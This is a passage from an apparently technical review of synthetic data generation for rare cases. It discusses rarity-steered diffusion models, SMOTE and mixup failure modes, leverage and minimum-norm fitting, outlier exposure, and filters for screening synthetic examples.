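$$\text{JS}(x) = \sum_i \log \sigma_i\big(J_f(x)\big),$$

where $J_f(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels and $\sigma_i$ are its singular values. Low scores tend to go with sparse regions of the image model's own training data, which for the model they used, DINOv2, was 142 million pictures. On a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the 25 rarest by distance to neighbours came from many different classes. By the new score, 60% were birds and 24% were planes, with many ostriches and stealth aircraft among them.

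Both groups then tested whether steered pictures improve a classifier. They trained networks to recognise 40 attributes of CelebA faces, such as glasses, with and without generated faces. An existing classifier supplied the labels for these, and each result is an average over three runs:

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real faces only | 0.815 | 0.710 | 0.746 |
| With 50,000 ordinary generated faces | 0.808 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
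| With 50,000 self-guided faces (2024) | 0.822 | 0.724 | 0.757 |
| With 30,000 faces steered by DINOv2 (2026) | 0.824 | 0.731 | 0.775 |

Ordinary generated faces didn't help, but steered ones helped slightly. The last F1 score looks too high, however. It equals the F1 calculated from the precision and recall beside it, while each of the other three is 0.013 or 0.014 below the F1 calculated from its own precision and recall, so Park and Um seem to have calculated the last one differently. Calculated the same way, the self-guided faces would score 0.770, which nearly closes the gap. The test faces came from the ordinary CelebA test set, so the table also doesn't show whether recognition improved on rare faces.

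How rare something is on the web or in a training set doesn't depend on the target distribution, so rarity alone isn't enough to choose which gaps to fill. Stealth aircraft are usually rare in both, but a program that will work at a civilian airport doesn't need examples of them.

### Training a generator to prefer rarity

Kim, Wi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization*, build the preference for rarity into the generator itself. For each text prompt, their program generates a group of pictures and uses the minority score as the reward $r$. It then compares each picture with its group,

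$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)},$$

and adjusts a small add-on to the network so that pictures with a positive $A$ become more likely. A penalty keeps the new model close to the original. The training changes only the first 40% of the denoising steps, where the overall layout of a picture forms. Generating a picture then takes one second, compared with 63 seconds for MinorityPrompt, an earlier method that tunes an extra word separately for each prompt.

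Kim and colleagues used the generator itself as a classifier instead of training another model on the pictures. They added noise to a photograph, predicted the noise once for each possible label and chose the label with the smallest error. With the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 81.7% on 1,000 photographs from sparse regions and from 79.2% to 82.5% on 1,000 from dense regions. But accuracy fell from 62.9% to 55.3% on one collection and from 81.8% to 76.8% on another, both of which contain many pictures with several objects.

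### What steering costs

Rare examples are easier to tell from impossible ones in mazes than in most photographs, because a path that crosses a wall is invalid. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, trained diffusion models on recorded paths and had them generate whole routes from a start to a goal. Ordinary generation missed some usable shortcuts. With the steering method of Um and colleagues, the model covered more of the maze but also produced more paths through walls.

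Lee and Choi reduced these errors by pulling each path back towards the recorded ones during generation:

1. Estimate the finished path from the current noisy one.
2. Find the recorded paths most similar to it and add the same amount of noise to them.
3. Find the main directions in which these neighbours vary, enough to account for 99% of their variation.
4. Remove everything from the new path that lies outside those directions.

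This kept the wider coverage and made the paths more feasible. The paper shows the result as drawings of sampled paths and doesn't count the failures, so the size of the trade-off is unknown. The correction also depends on nearby real examples, so it probably works worst in the emptiest regions.

For images, the closest equivalent to a wall check is a program that predicts how people would rate an image. Kim and colleagues found that MinorityPrompt lowered one such score, ImageReward, from 0.184 to −0.026 and another, HPSv2, from 0.254 to 0.241. Park and Um tested the same method with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured a slight rise in ImageReward, from 0.21 to 0.24. A third score, PickScore, fell from 21.49 to 21.32 in their test, and they argue that it is better at detecting noise and other flaws. Kim and colleagues' own method did well on ImageReward, at 0.228, but its score on the newer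 HPSv3 fell from 5.76 to 4.41. Most of the evidence suggests that making images rarer lowers their quality somewhat, though the size of the drop depends on the score. People may also simply like unusual images less, which wouldn't make those images bad training examples.

### A test in specialised domains

The most thorough recent test of learned generators on scarce data is *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (Zhang, Hussing and colleagues, August 2026). The researchers wanted robots to recognise injuries after a disaster. Their photographs show actors with make-up wounds and medical dummies in simulated emergencies. After removing unclear pictures, they had 362 photographs of 211 subjects. Four hours of work with dummies typically gave 8 to 16 usable pictures, whereas each generator they ran themselves could make at least 2,000 per class in under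 48 hours of computing.

The five tasks were to classify severe bleeding and injuries to the head, torso, arms and legs. For each task, the researchers put 70% of the subjects in the training set and the rest in the validation set, so no person appeared in both. They then used one of seven generators to enlarge the training set to 2,000 pictures per class. The baseline was AugMix, which blends randomly altered versions of the same photograph and makes no new scenes. They measured macro-recall, the share of each class that the classifier gets right, averaged over the classes.

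The main experiment used a small classifier trained on DINOv2 embeddings. When trained only on real data, it always predicted the most common class. Several generators improved on this, but none beat AugMix on all five tasks. Images from OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5 gave the best result for bleeding, 82.5%, probably because they showed exaggerated, textbook wounds that are easy to detect. For torso injuries, the same generator reached only 47.0%, which is worse than always giving the same answer.

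Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained from the pixels up. Averaging their results over the five tasks gives the following changes relative to AugMix, in percentage points:

| Generator | How it makes a picture | Average change | Worst and best task |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter | From the features of a real picture | +6.7 | −4.2, +32.6 |
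| Img2Img with DreamBooth | Alters a real picture, using a learned word for the injury | +4.2 | −0.9, +9.3 |
| Img2Img | Alters a real picture | +3.8 | −9.7, +21.8 |
| DreamBooth | From scratch, using a learned word for the injury | −2.2 | −8.2, +2.3 |
| StyleGAN2 | From scratch, trained only on these photographs | −2.2 | −20.5, +8.6 |
| Stable Diffusion | From scratch, after further training on these photographs | −4.7 | −9.5, +0.1 |
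| gpt-image-1.5 | From written prompts alone | −13.7 | −26.9, +4.7 |

Zhang and colleagues stress that no method wins consistently, but on average the three methods that start from a real picture beat AugMix, and the four that start without one do worse. The individual numbers are very uncertain, because each task had a single validation set of about 63 subjects.

The embeddings show a similar pattern. Methods that altered real pictures filled gaps between the real examples, while most Stable Diffusion pictures formed a separate cluster. In general, the closer a generator's output was to the real data, the more it helped. Some StyleGAN2 pictures were close because they were nearly copies of training photographs. In the bleeding class, 1.28% of StyleGAN2 pictures were closer to a training photograph than any two training photographs were to each other.

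However, being close to the real data was not enough. Zhang and colleagues picked about 50 clear, correctly labelled pictures from each of five of the generators and tested classifiers on them that had been trained on real photographs with AugMix. Recall was 11% to 45% higher than on comparable real photographs. The generated pictures were mostly easy cases, without the dirt, bad lighting and awkward angles of the real ones.

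Examples that a classifier already labels correctly with high confidence barely move the boundary between classes. With the usual loss function for a yes-or-no task, the adjustment from one example is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the correct answer. An example for which the classifier gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 therefore has a fiftieth of the effect of one for which it gives 0.5.

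A weakness of this finding is that people selected the pictures for clarity, and clear pictures are likely to be easy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the selection may have biased the sample. When they added the selected pictures to the real ones and applied AugMix to all of them, the Img2Img pictures improved on AugMix alone in four of the five tasks. Those from DreamBooth and gpt-image-1.5 made results worse in four of the five.

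They also ran the test on photographs of robot welds, sorting them into good and defective. With 500 real pictures per class, expanded to 2,000, AugMix reached 80.5% and the generators between 75.4% and 77.8%. Real data alone, apparently 2,000 pictures per class, gave 77.5%. If so, Img2Img made 500 real pictures about as useful as 2,000, but AugMix did better with very little computation.

None of the seven generators steered towards sparse regions, so one would expect them to produce easy, typical pictures. The study is strong evidence against default generation in such domains, but it does not show whether steering would have produced useful hard cases or only more broken ones.

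### Language models

A language model can write rare cases as text, or as table rows put into words, such as "age 42, occupation nurse". *Beyond the Norm* (2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, describes the writing of clinical notes for research on rare diseases as one use. Like image generators, language models favour common output by default, and a popular setting makes this worse. The model chooses each word at random according to its probability $p_i$, but users often lower the "temperature" $T$ to get more reliable text, which changes the probabilities to

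$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose a row is rare because it combines three unlikely values, each with a probability of 10% against 90% for a common alternative. At a sampling temperature of $T = 1$, the model generates this combination about once in 1,000 tries. At $T = 0.5$, the probability of each unlikely value drops to 1.2%, and the combination appears about once in 550,000 tries.

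Users can get around this by asking for the rare case by name, for example a patient with botulism. The name sets the topic, but the details still come from what the model has learned. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), models need disproportionately more data to learn rare facts, and they often answer questions on rare topics with fluent but false statements. Varied prompts don't guarantee varied output either. Zhang and colleagues gave 2,000 prompts to gpt-image-1.5, varying the person's age, gender and background, and the pictures still looked much alike.

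The evidence on whether language models generate rare cases is mostly indirect. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a benchmark for rare words, cites a 2024 finding that generated text overuses frequent words and drops rare ones. This suggests that models repeat common cases, but a note written in common words can still describe a very unusual patient. A direct test would hide some real rare records from the model, then count how many of them it reproduces and how many of its other records match nothing real. The Montreal study did this for other generators.

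## How examples far from the data damage a model

An example far from the data can harm a model, but doesn't always. The most obvious cause of harm is a wrong label, but correctly labelled examples can also make predictions worse.

### Labels where nobody has looked

SMOTE takes the label of a new point from the two real examples on either side of it. A point far from the data has no such examples around it, so its label rests on an assumption. Suppose ten observations lie on the line $y = x$, at $x = 0.1, 0.2, \ldots, 1$, and an analyst wants a label for $x = 5$. A straight line through the ten points gives 5. A random forest, whose predictions are averages of observed labels, gives about 1. Both models fit the observations well, and the observations don't show which label is right.

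*Into the danger zone* (2026) derives guarantees for predictions outside the training range. How far beyond that range they hold depends on how smooth the true function is, which an analyst usually has to assume.

Ramlan and Kronberger (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, tested guessed labels directly. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data, and such formulas often give extreme predictions outside the training range. The hope was that a steadier "teacher" model could supply labels that keep the formula in check. The procedure, which they applied to six datasets, works as follows:

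1. Scale the features, fit a kernel density estimate to the training inputs, and find the tenth of the examples where the density is lowest.
2. Pick one of these at random and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every feature.
3. Label the new input with the teacher's prediction.
4. Repeat until there is roughly one synthetic example for every nine real ones.
5. Train a "student" model with and without the synthetic examples, and compare its errors on test inputs inside and outside the well-covered region.

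Four models each served as both teacher and student: a neural network, a random forest and two versions of symbolic regression. One version selected the formula with the lowest training error, and the other gave up some accuracy for a simpler formula. Outside the well-covered region, the error fell in 52 of the 96 combinations of dataset, teacher and student, and 43 of these improvements were statistically significant. The cases where the error rose had no equivalent test.

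The choice of teacher mattered a great deal. For the simpler formula as student, the error outside the well-covered region changed as follows on five of the datasets (on the sixth, both teachers lowered it):

| Dataset | Neural network as teacher | Random forest as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| AF1 | −39% | +19% |
| AF2 | −50% | −23% |
| Red wine | +31% | −17% |
| White wine | +17% | −16% |
| Pollen | −44% | −25% |

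Within each row, the synthetic inputs come from the same procedure, so the labels are the likely reason for the difference. The worst result was on AF2, where a neural network's error became about five times as large when the simpler formula supplied the labels. When the neural network supplied the labels on the same dataset, the errors of the other three models fell by 46% to 50%. The neural network was probably the best model for that dataset, and each model moved towards the accuracy of the one that labelled its synthetic inputs.

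Ramlan and Kronberger suggest training several versions and choosing among them with validation data from the well-covered region, because they found that models that improved there almost always improved outside it too. But their results include exceptions that this check would have missed. On the red wine data, the simpler formula taught by the neural network improved by 7% inside the region but got 31% worse outside it. On the pollen data, a random forest taught by the simpler formula improved by 2% inside and got 55% worse outside.

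These synthetic inputs were also quite close to real ones. For more distant inputs, the teachers would probably have made larger errors.

### One point that dominates the fit

Suppose that the true curve in the ten-point example rises to 1 and then stays flat. The forest's label for $x = 5$ is then correct, but adding the point (5, 1) to the training data still ruins a straight-line fit:

| Added point | Leverage | Slope of the line | Prediction at $x=0.1$ (truth 0.1) | Prediction at $x=1$ (truth 1) |
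|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| (1.5, 1) | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| (5, 1) | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

Leverage is the amount by which the fitted value at a point changes when that point's own label changes by 1. For a straight line fitted by least squares, it is

$$h_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_i - \bar x)^2}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar x)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of points and $\bar x$ the mean of their $x$-values. It can't exceed 1, and over all the points it adds up to 2, so the average among eleven points is 0.18. With a leverage of 0.96, the point at $x = 5$ almost fixes the height of the line there by itself. If its label were 2 instead of 1, the line at $x = 5$ would rise by 0.96.

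Both added labels are correct. The harm comes from a model too simple for the wider range, since a straight line cannot follow a curve that rises and then levels off. A line with one bend at $x = 1$ would fit all eleven points exactly.

Whether the flatter line is worse overall depends on the target distribution. Adding (5, 1) raises the average squared error at the ten original positions from 0 to 0.061, but it lowers the squared error at $x = 5$ from 16 to 0.025. The flatter line has the lower average error if more than about one input in 260 falls at $x = 5$ in use and the others fall at the original positions. If no real inputs are that far out, adding the point only increases the error.

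Looking for badly fitted points is a poor way to find a dominant one. The error at a training point is

$$y_i - \hat y_i = (1 - h_i)\,\big(y_i - \hat y_{(i)}\big),$$

where $\hat y_{(i)}$ is the prediction of a line fitted without that point. For (5, 1) this is $0.04 \times (1 - 5) = -0.16$, which is smaller in size than the errors at six of the ten real points. The outlier seems to fit well because it has pulled the line towards itself.

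Checking leverage point by point can also fail, because generators often produce many similar examples. Ten copies of (5, 1) lower the slope further, to 0.11, but each copy has a leverage of only 0.10, the average for twenty points.

### Correct labels in a flexible model

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding correctly labelled examples can raise a model's error, even if the model is large enough to fit all its training points. A flexible model can fit the same points in many ways, and the training method determines which fit it learns. An extra example can change that fit and make predictions worse elsewhere in feature space.

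They study linear models with more coefficients than examples. The training method chooses the exact fit with the minimum norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Their illustration has three features. As a numerical example, suppose the true rule is $y = x_1 + x_3$ and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with label 1. The minimum-norm fit has coefficients (0, 0, 1). It misses the effect of $x_1$ but correctly gives $x_2$ no effect.

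Now add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct label, 1. The first two coefficients must add up to 1, and the smallest sum of squares comes from splitting this equally, so the new fit is (½, ½, 1). The model is now half right about $x_1$ but has become wrong about $x_2$. If the features are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the first two have variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the average squared error on new inputs changes from

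$$\lambda_1 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}{4}.$$

It rises whenever $\lambda_2 > 3\lambda_1$. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 9$, for example, it goes from 1 to 2.5.

The general result has the same form. If $v$ is the change in the coefficients due to the extra examples, $w$ is what the new fit still misses, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, then

$$L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}} = v^\top \Sigma v + 2\,w^\top \Sigma v.$$

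The first term is the benefit of fitting the extra examples and is never negative. The second term measures the side effects and can be negative. In the example, the terms are 2.5 and −4, so the error rises by 1.5.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the error can't rise under any of these conditions:

- The features are uncorrelated and all have the same variance.
- The real and extra examples together cover every direction in feature space.
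- There is only one extra example, and it lies along an eigenvector of $\Sigma$ (one of the data's own axes of variation).

The example (1, 1, 0) meets none of them. Adding (1, 0, 0) too, also with the correct label, would meet the second condition and reduce the error to 0. Here, adding one example in an empty part of the space is worse than adding none, but adding both is better. Raghunathan and colleagues also show that a large rise in error is possible only if the true rule is considerably more complex (has a larger norm) than the fit to the real data.

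Extra examples close to the real data can also cause this problem. In another illustration, the true curve is a staircase, and the few training points lie close to a straight line. A smooth curve fitted to those points is nearly straight and predicts well. Adding points right beside the real ones, on the same flat steps, forces the curve to bend locally, which makes its predictions very inaccurate where data are sparse.

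The paper's remedy is robust self-training, which needs a large supply of unlabelled inputs from the target distribution. The analyst first trains a model on the real data alone and uses it to label those inputs. The final model must fit the real and extra examples while staying as close as possible to the first model on the unlabelled inputs. This penalises changes to the coefficient of a feature that varies a lot. In the example above, this gives (0.9, 0.1, 1) instead of (½, ½, 1), and the error falls to 0.1. For linear regression without noise, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the final model never does worse than the first.

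Neural networks have no such guarantee. In the main image experiment, the extra examples were pictures altered to fool the model. Training on them lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%. Robust self-training with 500,000 unlabelled pictures recovered a little over half of the loss, raising accuracy to 91.8%. The loss was larger with smaller training sets, so it may matter more to people who generate data because they have little of it. But the alterations were too small for a person to notice, so these pictures are rather different from new examples in a sparse region.

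### Points in another class's territory

SMOTE relies on the assumption that the space between two rare examples belongs to the rare class, which can fail when a seed is isolated. Suppose that fraud cases have values between 8 and 10 on some feature, that honest transactions lie around 0, and that someone has mislabelled one honest transaction at 0 as fraud. Its nearest "fraud" neighbours are all at 8 or above, so SMOTE spreads synthetic points across the gap between 0 and those neighbours. If balancing the classes takes 23 synthetic points per seed, this one error adds 23 more false fraud cases, nearly half of them below 4. Copying the mislabelled transaction 23 times would add as many false cases, but all of them would be at 0.

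Yang and Cha (2021), in *GMOTE*, warn that such synthetic outliers can harm the classification of both classes. They look for outlying seeds before generating anything. They fit a mixture of normal distributions to the rare class and calculate each example's squared Mahalanobis distance from each component,

$$d^2 = (x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the component's mean and covariance. This measures distance relative to the component's own spread. In a large normal sample with $M$ features, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $M$ degrees of freedom, which shows how unusual a given distance is. They discard the most unusual examples, fit the mixture again and generate from that.

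Removing outliers from a sparse region can do harm. A lone example far from the rest of its class may be a recording error, but it may also be the only record of a group that the sample otherwise missed. Distance alone can't distinguish the two cases, so someone has to inspect the example.

Correctly labelled seeds can cause the same problem if the rare class has separate parts with the common class in between. Suppose one part has only four examples. Each has three neighbours in that part, so the other two of SMOTE's usual five come from another part of the rare class. Two-fifths of the synthetic points from these seeds will then lie on lines across the gap. Khorshidi and Aickelin (2020), in *A Synthetic Over-sampling method with Minority and Majority classes for imbalance problems*, argue that a few such points do little damage. They become misleading when they land where the common class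 is dense, or when there are enough of them to form a new region. Khorshidi and Aickelin's method checks a candidate's nearest neighbours from both classes and drops the candidate if they all belong to the common class. If the closest neighbour is common but at least one of the others is rare, it moves the candidate towards the closest rare one.

Mixup, a popular technique for training image classifiers, crosses class borders on purpose. It blends any two training examples and blends their labels in the same proportion:

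$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j.$$

An equal blend of a handwritten "1" and a handwritten "5" therefore gets the label "half 1, half 5". Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, noticed that some of these blends look like an "8". They call this manifold intrusion. The manifold is the set of all valid inputs, here pictures of digits, and the blend lies on it with the wrong label. If a real "8" lies at the same point, no model can fit both labels.

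Guo and colleagues tested mixup with its default settings on eight image datasets. It lowered the error on four and raised it on the other four. On CIFAR-100, the error fell from 25.6% to 21.1%, but with only a fifth of the training pictures it rose from 28.5% to 29.4%. The increases were mostly small. On handwritten digits, the model trained with mixup got five more of the 10,000 test pictures wrong, which could be chance. Guo and colleagues believe that intrusion causes much of the harm, though they didn't count how often it happened.

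According to the paper that introduced AdaMixUp, an improved version of mixup, synthetic examples need not look real. Where no valid input exists, there is no true label to contradict, so a blended label there can't be wrong. It only makes the model change gradually from one example to the next, which is a form of regularisation. AdaMixUp trains a second network to tell blends from real pictures and favours blends that this network easily recognises as fakes. An ordinary quality filter would do the opposite, keeping a blend that looks like an "8" and throwing away an obvious double exposure.

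AdaMixUp had a lower error than both mixup and ordinary training on all eight datasets. Removing the second network raised its error on CIFAR-100 from 21.0% to 24.8%, worse than plain mixup. On CIFAR-10, the error rose only from 3.5% to 3.8%, against 5.5% for ordinary training, so most of the improvement there did not depend on the second network. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) takes a simpler approach and restricts mixup to examples that are close to each other.

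The argument that off-manifold labels are harmless applies only to a model flexible enough to fit off-manifold regions without changing its predictions elsewhere. A straight line is not that flexible, so the point at $x = 5$ could do a lot of damage even if no real input ever occurred there.

### Why "far" is hard to define

These problems would be easier to avoid with a general rule for how far from the training data a synthetic example can safely be. One possible rule, which works with two or three features but not with many, is to stay inside the convex hull of the training data. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of real examples, so staying inside it would seem to rule out extrapolation.

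Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about $N$ training points spread evenly over a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point from the same ball lies inside their convex hull tends to

$$1 \ \text{ if } N > \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}, \qquad 0 \ \text{ if } N < \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}.$$

For 100 dimensions, the threshold is about 11 trillion examples. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the intuition that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional object lies close to its surface. The outermost 5% of the radius contains about 10% of the area of a disc but 99.4% of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball. A new point is therefore almost certain to be near the surface, where it lies farther out than the others in some direction.

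Real pictures behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues used a pretrained network to turn a million ImageNet training pictures and 100,000 test pictures into embeddings of 512 numbers. When they used only 10 randomly chosen coordinates, 90% of the test pictures were inside the hull of the training pictures. That fell to 26% with 20 coordinates and 1% with 30. New points can fall outside the hull even when the data vary in only a few ways, for example along a single curve that winds through many dimensions.

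Networks classify such pictures well, so a prediction isn't unreliable just because the picture lies outside the hull. Using the hull to screen synthetic examples here would accept every SMOTE point, since they all lie inside it, even those in the wrong class's region, and would reject almost every genuine new example. A point's distance from the hull may be more informative. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that all the test pictures in its authors' earlier image experiments were outside the hull, but only by a limited amount.

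*Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives an example in which distance alone is also misleading. The quantity to predict repeats with a fixed period, and the training data cover 61% of one period. Many distant inputs are a whole number of periods away from a point that the data cover. A formula with the correct period predicted the answers for these inputs with an error of about $10^{-16}$. Yet these inputs were farther from the training data on average than the inputs whose answers the data did not determine (1.16 against 0.82), and an ensemble of models disagreed more about them. A rule that rejected distant inputs would mostly have rejected inputs that the formula could predict.

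An analyst who knows the period of the true relation can safely label distant points that anyone else would have to guess. How far is too far therefore depends on what the analyst knows about that relation and on what the model can represent.

### Using outliers to train rejection

Distant examples can be useful if their label makes a more modest claim, namely that the input belongs to no known class. A classifier that has only ever seen cats and dogs will call a photograph of a car one or the other, often with high confidence. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) adds a second term to the training objective to prevent this:

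$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[L(f(x), y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[L_{\text{OE}}(f(x'))\big].$$

The first term is the usual loss on the known classes. For a classifier, the second term trains the model to give every known class the same probability when the input $x'$ is an outlier, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The original method used real data from other datasets as outliers, and the trained models also became better at detecting kinds of outlier that were not in their training data.

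Another option is to add a class for outliers, as *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) does for a program that sorts requests by what the customer wants. It makes synthetic outliers by blending the embeddings of two requests from different classes and labelling the result "out of scope", whereas mixup would label such a blend "half of each". Manifold intrusion is possible here too, since a blend of two kinds of request may resemble a third kind that the program should accept.

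The number of artificial outliers matters as well as their position. Steinbuss and Böhm (2020), in *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones*, point out that this number sets the model's prior probability that an input is an outlier, and that many people who propose methods for generating outliers don't discuss this. Doubling the number doubles the odds that a well-fitted model gives to "outlier" at every location, so the model will reject more genuine inputs near the edge of the data.

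Outliers very far from the data add little. Like the easy generated pictures of injuries, they barely change a model that already recognises them with confidence. A distant example with the *wrong* label is a different matter. In a simple logistic classifier, each training example changes the coefficients in proportion to

$$(y - p)\,x,$$

where $y$ is the label (1 for an outlier, 0 for a known input), $p$ is the predicted probability of an outlier and $x$ is the input. For a distant example with the wrong label, $y - p$ can be close to 1 in size and $x$ is large, so the example pulls hard on the model, much as the point at $x = 5$ pulled on the line.

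Many methods aim for outliers just beyond the known data. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) starts from the centre of a class in embedding space and moves in a direction in which real examples hardly vary. It stops where the new point is more unusual than 95% of held-out real examples but less unusual than the top 1%. Closer points would be impossible to separate from real data, and much more distant ones would be too easy to separate. About 4% of real examples fall in the same range, so the method allows some overlap.

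*BOOD* (Liao, Yang et al., 2025) instead takes the real examples closest to the border between two classes and pushes their embeddings just across it. A diffusion model then turns the results into pictures. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, a classifier that accepted 95% of known inputs also wrongly accepted 10.7% of outliers, averaged over five sets, compared with 40.3% for the best earlier method, which sampled from regions of low density. With 100 ImageNet classes, the improvement was much smaller, from 38.8% to 35.4%. *ARES* (2025), by contrast, moves outliers away from the known region, on the grounds that outliers modelled on the training data are of limited quality.

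Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues (2023), in *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection*, varied the distance more directly. They trained a program to find objects in images and flag unfamiliar ones. Their generator drew candidates from its model of the known objects and kept the least likely one as an outlier, so drawing more candidates gave a more extreme outlier. As the number of candidates rose, detection of unfamiliar objects improved and then declined. They attribute the decline to outliers too far away to show the model where the boundary lies. When they drew 200 candidates and kept more of them, detection also got worse, because some of those labelled as outliers lay well within the known data.

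## Screening the examples and deciding how many to add

Analysts combine several screens because no single distance cutoff separates useful synthetic examples from harmful ones. Fast screens that reliably reject impossible examples should run first, because later screens compare each example with its neighbours or with a model's predictions, and any impossible examples that remain would distort those comparisons.

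### Rules and distances

Without any statistics, a program can use domain rules to discard examples with a negative age, a value of 0.4 in a yes-or-no column or a path through a wall. But an example can satisfy these rules and still be false. In the Montreal survey, about three-quarters of the unsampled combinations that obeyed the rule about small children matched nobody.

Discarding examples also changes the distribution of those that remain. For example, if density sampling uses a bump 4.2 years wide around a three-year-old, the draws average 3 years, but after the program discards the negative ages, the rest average 4.7. If a rule rejects a large share of the candidates, changing the generator is better than continuing to filter its output.

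The next screen compares the distance from each synthetic example to its nearest real example with the distances between real examples and their nearest real neighbours. A synthetic example whose distance is smaller than almost all of these is probably a copy, and one whose distance is larger than almost all of them is an outlier.

The upper limit should be a percentile, such as the 95th, not the largest distance. In the earlier fraud example, the genuine cases lay between 8 and 10 and one mislabelled transaction lay at 0. The largest real-to-real distance is 8, and it comes from the mislabelled transaction. With that limit, every false point on the lines between 0 and 8 would pass.

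A distance screen doesn't check labels. It also rarely rejects SMOTE's synthetic examples, because each one lies on the line segment between two real examples, so it is within half the segment's length of the nearer one.

A strict limit on distance or density is particularly risky here because it removes the rare examples that the analyst wanted. Suppose a filter accepts 95% of held-out real examples. The 5% it rejects are the ones in the emptiest places, so if 2% of real inputs fall in the sparse region, the filter could reject all of them. One remedy is to scale the limit locally, by comparing the distance from a synthetic example to its seed with the distance from that seed to its nearest real neighbour. Synthetic examples can then lie farther from an isolated seed than from a crowded one. But an isolated seed may be an error, so somebody should check it first.

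### Checking the labels of the neighbours

Edited nearest neighbours, an old cleaning method, removes an example if most of its nearest neighbours (usually three) belong to another class. People often run it after SMOTE, on real and synthetic examples together. Sáez, Luengo and colleagues (2015), in *SMOTE–IPF*, compared it with an iterative filter that lets several models vote:

1. Balance the classes with SMOTE.
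2. Split the enlarged training set at random into nine equal parts and train a decision tree on each.
3. Let all nine trees classify the whole set, and remove every example that more than half of them get wrong.
4. Repeat from step 2 until three rounds in a row have each removed less than 1% of the original number of examples.

SMOTE has to be applied before the screening, because trees trained on an unbalanced set might have so few rare examples to learn from that their votes would remove the whole rare class.

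On nine real datasets with many noisy or borderline examples, ROC-AUC averaged 0.696 with no resampling, 0.728 with SMOTE, 0.735 with SMOTE and neighbour editing, and 0.754 with SMOTE and the iterative filter. The iterative filter improved on plain SMOTE on all nine datasets. However, the final model was a single decision tree, the kind of learner that resampling tends to help most.

The two filters removed very different examples:

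| Dataset | Real rare examples removed by editing | By the iterative filter | Synthetic examples removed by editing | By the iterative filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland | 87.9% | 29.3% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Ecoli | 48.6% | 2.1% | 0% | 4.5% |
| Hepatitis | 49.7% | 1.7% | 0% | 18.0% |
| Pima | 42.8% | 19.3% | 0.7% | 17.9% |
| Breast | 40.4% | 31.5% | 38.5% | 30.7% |

On the Cleveland data, neighbour editing removed nearly all the real rare examples and kept every synthetic one. None of the 35 real rare examples has a majority of neighbours from its own class, so the rule treats them as errors. The synthetic examples probably pass because they lie close to other synthetic examples with the same label. A simple precaution is to filter only the synthetic examples and to look for their neighbours only among the real ones.

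The iterative filter can also fail when many examples share an error. If a generator puts 200 wrongly labelled points in one place, each of the nine subsets contains about 22 of them, which may be enough for every tree to learn the wrong label.

Another option is to screen the seeds before generating anything. Misran, Anuar and Khairuddin (2026), in *NADOS*, give each rare example a reliability score. It is high if many of the five nearest neighbours share the example's class and the common-class neighbours are relatively far away. Examples that score below 0.35 produce no synthetic points. A difficulty score then decides how many points each remaining seed gets:

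$$D = \tfrac12\left(1 - \left|\tfrac{2m}{k} - 1\right|\right) + \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac{m}{k}\right),$$

where $m$ of the $k$ neighbours belong to the rare class. The method multiplies the two scores to get the seed's share. With $k = 5$, the difficulty is highest, at 0.7, for a seed with two rare-class neighbours, and it is 0 for a seed with five. Like ADASYN, the method therefore generates nothing from an example at the edge of the data whose neighbours all belong to its own class.

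Misran and colleagues tested this on 22 tables with four kinds of classifier, after giving up to 20% of the training examples a wrong label. The full method's F1 score averaged 0.743, compared with 0.733 for SMOTE, 0.735 with the reliability screen alone and 0.718 with the difficulty score alone. SMOTE followed by neighbour editing scored 0.703, so the editing made SMOTE's results worse in this test. They didn't test training without resampling, so the study shows only that screening improves SMOTE slightly when labels are noisy.

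### A direct check with hidden examples

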